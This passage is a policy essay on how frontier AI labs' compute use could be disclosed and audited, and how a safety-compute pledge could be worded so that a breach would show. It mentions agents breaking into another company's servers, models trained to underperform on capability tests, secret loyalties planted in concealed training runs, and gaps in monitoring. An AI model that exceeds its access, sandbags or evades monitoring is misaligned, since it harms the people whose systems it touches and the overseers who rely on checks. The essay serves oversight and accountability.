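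Paying evaluators raises a similar problem. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Yet according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), it is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

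### Letting everyone look

Besides shares of compute, labs could usefully publish a regular report on the models they use only internally, covering what the models can do, who uses them and for what, which safeguards apply and who makes the decisions. Figures on use would matter most for detecting a hidden workforce of AI agents. A lab that had to list its ten largest internal users of AI would probably have to include 100,000 agents working round the clock. The lab could give the exact figures to a regulator and publish rounded ones.

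Plan A, a proposed agreement between the US and China in the AI 2040 scenario, includes a far more radical version. Dean and Larsen hope that a year gained by slowing down would give governments time to adopt something like it. Under Plan A's preferred option, total research transparency, companies would do all their frontier research in special data centres that log everything, and American and Chinese auditors would verify this. Nearly all the code, experiments and prompts would be open to anyone who asked for them. Only the models themselves, some of the data and a few other sensitive items would stay secret.

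The argument for making the logs public is that plotters can fool a small team of auditors more easily than the whole world, because they can't predict which analyses strangers will run. Plan A ranks making abuse of power harder as the second most important benefit, after better decisions by governments and companies.

The drawback of total transparency is that rivals would get most of the research. Plan A very roughly guesses that about 67 percent of new algorithmic ideas would leak. About 47 percent would leak if outsiders saw only redacted reports but researchers could still come and go from the secure site, taking ideas with them. If researchers and auditors had to stay inside and couldn't communicate with anyone, the figure would be about 14 percent. The remaining option, banning large-scale AI research, would leave no such research to inspect.

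Even total transparency would leave gaps that a plotter could use. The secret part of the database would hold some of the training data, where an examiner would look for signs of a secret loyalty. Most ordinary use of AI would run in separate data centres, and some of it would leave no stored transcripts. A few hundred agents working on political strategy might pass there as normal corporate use, though any running without transcripts would be limited to models behind the frontier.

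### When the chief executive is the suspect

The checks differ most in how much they depend on the lab's own leaders.

| Check | Who controls the record? | Who chooses the checker? | What may staff read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published compute shares | The lab | The lab, unless a law or regulator decides | The public summary |
| Supplier's records | The supplier | A regulator, if there is one | Usually nothing |
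| Tamper-evident log | The lab, but outsiders hold the hashes | Anyone with the hashes and access to the log can check | Their own jobs, if the lab allows it |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | The lab | The lab | Published reports, with redactions |
| Total research transparency | The companies, under government supervision | Governments, and anyone who is interested | Nearly everything |

Apart from total transparency, none of these measures would do much alone against a chief executive who controls the log and can dismiss the auditor, but together they could do more. Suppose Heron's lab sends its hashes to its supplier and the directors choose the auditor. The supplier's bill fixes the total at 7.2 million GPU-hours, so the auditor can ask about any hours missing from the log. The hashes stop anyone from relabelling Heron afterwards, and the chief executive can't end the audit without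 the directors' agreement.

Companies listed in the US already have to let a committee of independent directors hire and oversee their financial auditor. This protection is weaker if the chief executive chooses the directors, and it would then be safer for a regulator to do this instead.

Staff could also see a version of the account. It might list each project above 1,000 chips by code name, with its GPU-hours, broad category and responsible executive. This would not reveal any methods, but a safety lead could see which projects grew while her own team lacked compute, and an engineer could check whether the list omits a job she knows is running.

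Governments could also abuse these tools. Someone who could read every lab's log, or shut down its chips, would be well placed to seize power. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralise information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

### Secrets, costs and disputed labels

Labs have good reason to worry about trade secrets, because competitors could use even six percentages published every fortnight to estimate when a large training run had started. Delaying publication by a few months would remove most of the figures' value to rivals, and an auditor could still see them immediately. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less essential than verification, and the public figures are probably the least useful part for catching a concealed project.

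Security is a harder problem, because a database that links every job to its code, data and transcripts would be a valuable target for spies, and a plotter inside the lab could use it to watch colleagues. The lab could leave the code and transcripts where they are now and store only their hashes in the central log. An auditor could then request a particular file and use the hash to check that it was the original. The log should also record each request, so that nobody could browse the files unseen.

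Labs already keep much of this information to run their clusters, so the main expense of an audit would be skilled people. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in outside evaluation, or about $400 million a year between them. That is about 1 percent of Anthropic's yearly spending on compute and infrastructure, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The investment also covers testing of models and safeguards, so an audit of compute alone should cost much less.

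People will also argue about which category a job belongs in. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely, but they think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't use the other categories to make its models much more capable. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) worry that vague counting rules also let companies stay under legal thresholds. They want standards that are hard to game, consistent across companies, and don't discourage safety work. For example, a lab that had to count its safety tests towards a compute limit would have a reason to run fewer of them.

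The line between safety and capabilities matters much less for finding a concealed project, because a run that gives a model a secret loyalty might honestly be labeled as either. A reviewer needs each run to have a specific purpose, a named approver and files that match, and people can agree on those even if they disagree about what counts as safety.

Labs may also game whatever the account measures without lying directly. A lab that wanted to report little capabilities research could buy the work from another company or run it through a model it sells to the public. Dean and Larsen propose that companies state in each disclosure that they aren't doing such things. The benefit is mostly legal, because a false statement is easier to punish than a misleading percentage.

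### What the law requires

Neither California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, nor the EU's AI Act requires labs to publish how they divide their compute. SB 53 places its main duties on companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, if they assess such risks from their internal use of models, send summaries to the state.

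Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first put compute disclosures in the framework covered by SB 53, which forbids materially false statements about following it. But the fine is at most $1 million per violation, roughly the cost of using 10,000 chips for two days. They therefore want companies to move the disclosures quickly to a channel with serious legal liability, such as financial reports. The chief executive of a company listed in the US has to certify those reports personally, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. The threat of prosecution might deter the accountants and lawyers whose help someone planning to seize power would need, even if it may not deter that person.

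The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute they used in training and to give the figures to the AI Office if it asks. They also have to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. These rules cover individual models, mainly those a company puts on the European market, so a secret model for internal use could fall outside them.

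The US came close to using cloud companies as record keepers. A 2023 executive order would have required them to report foreign customers who trained very capable models, and Heim and colleagues proposed extending this to American customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. As of December 2026, a discussion draft before Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also includes auditing and embedded evaluators among its five principles for legislation. A legal duty to host evaluators would answer the objection that a lab can dismiss them.

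SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or someone at the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has violated SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give the person who filed a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. The company doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

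The cluster engineer who finds Heron probably isn't covered, because assessing catastrophic risk isn't her job. An unexplained job using 278 chips would also hardly count as a specific and substantial danger. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities or a superior, but she has no particular violation to report. A lab could close this gap without new legislation by giving every employee the right to ask the auditor what a job is for and promising in writing not to punish anyone for asking.

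## How could a compute pledge be written so that a breach would show?

A lab that wants people to trust its compute pledge has to word it so that some possible set of figures would count as a breach. An auditor can establish that a safety team received 3 percent of the lab's compute last quarter, but whether that breaks the pledge depends on what the lab promised. OpenAI worded its 2023 pledge so loosely that it can still say it is keeping it.

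### Six things to fix

| What to fix | Wording a lab can dodge | Wording a lab can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | "Our compute" | All the compute the lab owns or rents, including idle chips |
| Period | "Over four years" | Every calendar quarter |
| Chip quality | Any chips | H100-equivalents, with a minimum on the newest chips |
| Purpose | "Safety" | Named kinds of work, with named exclusions |
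| Reporter | The lab, when it chooses | An outside auditor, on a fixed date |
| Breach | Nothing stated | A debt or penalty that starts automatically |

People often quote safety targets without the denominator, which makes very different promises sound alike. As Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A budget includes salaries, so a lab could move towards that target by hiring people without giving anyone more chips. If the target is a share of research compute, a lab can raise that share by reclassifying other research as product work. Total compute is harder to understate, since suppliers have their own records of much of it.

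Converting chips to H100-equivalents accounts for differences in arithmetic speed but not in memory or the connections between chips. A team with plenty of old chips might still be unable to run a large experiment, so the pledge also needs to include a minimum allocation of the newest chips.

### What OpenAI's 20 percent for monitoring measures

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the monitoring of its models. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that this monitoring requires compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", and that this figure varies a lot between workloads.

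The denominator is therefore only the inference that OpenAI monitors. In August this covered reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model, plus all use of the newer Astra model with tools. It excluded most customer use and the part of training that adjusts a model's parameters.

Within a day, news coverage began to lose track of what the 20 percent was a percentage of. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the overhead as an additional 20 percent burden on "aspects of training". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, correctly wrote that the figure applies to what the monitoring system covers, but the headline left that out.

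Monitoring like this couldn't by itself satisfy a pledge to spend 20 percent of all a lab's compute on safety. It needs 20 units of compute for every 100 units of inference, so even if the lab used all its compute for monitored inference and the monitoring itself, monitoring would take up 20 of every 120 units, or 16.7 percent. If monitored inference takes up 15 percent of the lab's compute, monitoring takes up 3 percent.

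A pledge of a fixed block of compute is much easier to meet this way. If OpenAI's compute has tripled every year, a fifth of what it had in July 2023 is now about 0.7 percent of its total. Monitoring would use that much once monitored inference reached about 4 percent of the total. OpenAI's post doesn't link the monitoring to the 2023 pledge. In a separate discussion of alignment research, OpenAI says it is investing "aggressively" but gives no figure.

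A lab can also meet a pledge of 20 percent of its total compute by defining safety loosely enough. The table uses an invented lab with 100 units of compute, and each row adds one more kind of work to the definition.

| Work that counts as safety | Units | Safety share so far |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 1 | 1% |
| Safety tests before release | 2 | 3% |
| Monitoring of the lab's own models | 3 | 6% |
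| Filters that catch misuse by customers | 4 | 10% |
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 10 | 20% |

All five kinds of work are useful and can fairly be called safety, so the lab could truthfully report that safety gets 20 percent of its compute while alignment research gets 1 percent. It could even count the compute it used to investigate its own accidents. Experts told Fortune that the compute for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

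If a pledge counts monitoring as safety compute, a lab could also raise its reported safety compute by doing more risky training. Monitoring uses compute in proportion to the work it covers, so a lab that doubled its riskiest training would roughly double the compute it uses for monitoring.

Dean and Larsen's proposed disclosure lists misuse filters separately from other research, which would help. But it wouldn't show whether a lab had kept a pledge of compute to alignment research. A good deal of alignment research probably also makes models more capable, and the disclosure would count that work as capabilities research.

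### Proposed minimums

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes a rule meant to avoid defining safety. The US government would require each frontier company to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on "transparent" safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

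Transparent here means the company publishes the code and results. Auditors would check that it had published them, instead of judging whether each project was about safety. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. Compute it donated to safety nonprofits would also count toward the pledge.

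Publication could make the research worse, though, because a company may refuse to use its best code in experiments if the code will leak. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some material, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for more exceptions. It would start with a minimum of about 5 percent of compute, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities, and raise the minimum once the rules seemed to work. It also suggests that companies and the government pilot a minimum of 5 to 20 percent now.

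ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, asks for something less drastic. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. Companies would commit to giving safety 25 percent of their compute by the time models reach 205, and more after that.

The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where ptd says safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. The 205 seems to come from comparing disasters. ptd estimates that the attack on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the worst AI attack so far, did $3–6 billion in damage, and that Chernobyl did $700 billion. ptd also assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points of ECI. Going from 169 to 205 is about seven doublings, which would turn $3–6 billion into roughly $440–880 billion.

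ptd calls this reasoning heavily simplified and the proposal itself obviously not enough, but thinks companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent. The nuclear comparison also suits a broad definition of safety better than a narrow one. A plant's containment building and emergency cooling resemble monitoring and filters more than they resemble research.

If a pledge is triggered by a score, it also needs to specify which models count. If only released models count, a lab could use a model that scores 210 internally for months without triggering the pledge. The lab could also train a model to do badly on the test, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this.

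### Gan's model of who should pay

Setting a minimum amount of compute for safety leaves less for other uses. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled whether that compute should come from customers or from capabilities research.

The model covers the period between an AI that automates coding and one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The lab gives 50 percent of its compute to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, humans have a 75 percent chance of permanently losing control of AI, a figure Gan takes from an illustration by the AI Futures Project. A regulator tries to reduce that risk under two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received in those 18 months, and no level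 of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the lab.

Two formulas do much of the work:

speed of safety learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

share of services lost, if customers pay = 1 − √(customer share ÷ 45%)

If the extra compute for safety comes from customers' share and the new shares stay constant, the 11.5 percent limit lets customers' share fall from 45 percent to 35.2 percent, and safety's share nearly triples to 14.8 percent. Safety learning becomes only about 36 percent faster, because half of it needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns to compute.

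Taking the compute from capabilities research instead removes 25 percent more risk per unit, because safety researchers get more time before each new level of capability. But it also delays the end of capabilities research, when its chips become free for customers. The table shows how much risk each source of compute removes per unit of lost services, in the model's own units.

| After capabilities research ends | Customers pay | Capabilities research pays |
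|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed chips | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Customers can use none of them | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Customers become the cheaper source if they can use more than 63.5 percent of all compute after capabilities research ends. Gan quotes Anthropic's share filing, in which the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" but warns that some of its infrastructure could turn out to be poorly suited to its needs.

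When customers pay and more of the safety compute is spent early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or to 14 percent if it starts at 25. Slowing capabilities research as well lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

Which source of compute is cheaper depends on the starting shares. Capabilities research becomes the cheaper source if it takes more than about 64 percent of compute, even when customers can use every freed chip. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to something other than paying customers, although some of that may not be research. The catastrophe figures are assumptions, not forecasts. In the model, the regulator can also see how the lab uses its compute and enforce the shares, so the results estimate the value of a pledge that the lab keeps.

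### The case against fixed shares

A lab that pledges a fixed share of its compute to safety has an incentive to relabel other work as safety. Suppose it spends $50 billion a year on compute and pledges 20 percent to safety, but actually spends 6 percent. By relabelling another 14 percent, it could avoid moving $7 billion of compute to safety work. Publication, audits and a narrow definition of safety make this harder. But a definition that excludes monitoring could lead the lab to neglect it, and monitoring may prevent more harm this year than research does. The lab could therefore make a separate promise about what it monitors, such as every reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's rule has this form, and an auditor can test it by looking for a run that nobody monitored.

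The pledge may also exceed what researchers can use. A quarter of a $50 billion annual compute budget is $12.5 billion, or $25 million for each of 500 researchers, and in Gan's formula extra safety compute has steeply diminishing returns. But OpenAI's superalignment team had too little compute, and automated researchers may use far more than people can. If the researchers do run out of good experiments, the lab could lend the spare chips to outside groups, as the AI Futures Project suggests.

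The objection about changing needs is harder to answer, because a lab can't know in 2027 what its safety research will require in 2029. Lifland distinguishes unconditional rules, which apply the same limit throughout, from conditional ones, which depend on a measure such as a risk assessment or a capability score. Conditional rules adapt better but give the lab more to argue about. Gan finds that committing to constant shares before anyone knows how safety research works sacrifices little, unless that research also makes models more capable. That exception is important because the AI Futures Project assumes that even its transparent safety research would speed up capabilities.

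Advocates of minimum shares also disagree about timing. ptd wants safety's share to grow as models become more capable. In Gan's model, it is better to spend more on safety early, relative to what customers get, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later risk. Both could be right about different kinds of safety work, since monitoring has to grow with the work it covers, while research is most useful if it comes first. The AI Futures Project admits that a constant limit on capabilities research gains most of its time early on, when extra time is least valuable.

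Short terms seem the best compromise. A lab could pledge a share of its compute for two years and allow itself to change that share only for quarters that haven't started, with public notice. That would let the lab adapt but stop it from lowering the pledge to excuse a past shortfall.

### A model pledge and two reports

The following pledge fixes all six elements. The 5 percent is only an example.

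> In each quarter of 2027 and 2028, our alignment researchers and outside ones to whom we lend chips will together use at least 5 percent of all the compute we own or rent, measured in H100-equivalent hours. At least half of the compute they use will be on the newest type of chip we use. Alignment research means work on making AI systems pursue the aims people give them, and does not include monitoring, product safeguards or tests before release. An auditor appointed by our independent directors will publish the compute figures within 45 days of the end of each quarter, and we will add twice any shortfall to the next quarter's minimum. We will publish the code and results of the alignment research within six months unless the auditor agrees to an exception.

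Suppose the lab has a million H100-equivalents. In a 90-day quarter they supply 2,160 million hours, so alignment research is due 108 million. The table shows two invented reports.

| Millions of H100-equivalent hours | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research by the lab | 95 | 41 |
| Alignment research by outsiders | 17 | 0 |
| Part of the above on the newest chips | 60 | 8 |
| Monitoring | 60 | 125 |
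| Product safeguards | 90 | 210 |
| Tests before release | 30 | 58 |
| Everything else, including idle chips | 1,868 | 1,726 |

In Report A, the lab kept the pledge, although it may still have refused some of its researchers' requests. Alignment research used 112 million hours, or 5.2 percent, and 54 percent of those hours were on the newest chips.

In Report B, the lab could announce that safety received 434 million hours, or 20.1 percent of its compute. But alignment research received only 1.9 percent, and only a fifth of that was on the newest chips, so the lab broke the pledge in two ways. The shortfall is 67 million hours. Doubling it adds 134 million hours to the next quarter's minimum, which rises to 242 million, or 11.2 percent if the lab's total compute stays the same.

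The lab could try to hide the shortfall by recording its monitoring as alignment research, which would bring the reported share to 7.7 percent. It would then have to publish code and results for 125 million hours of research it had not done.
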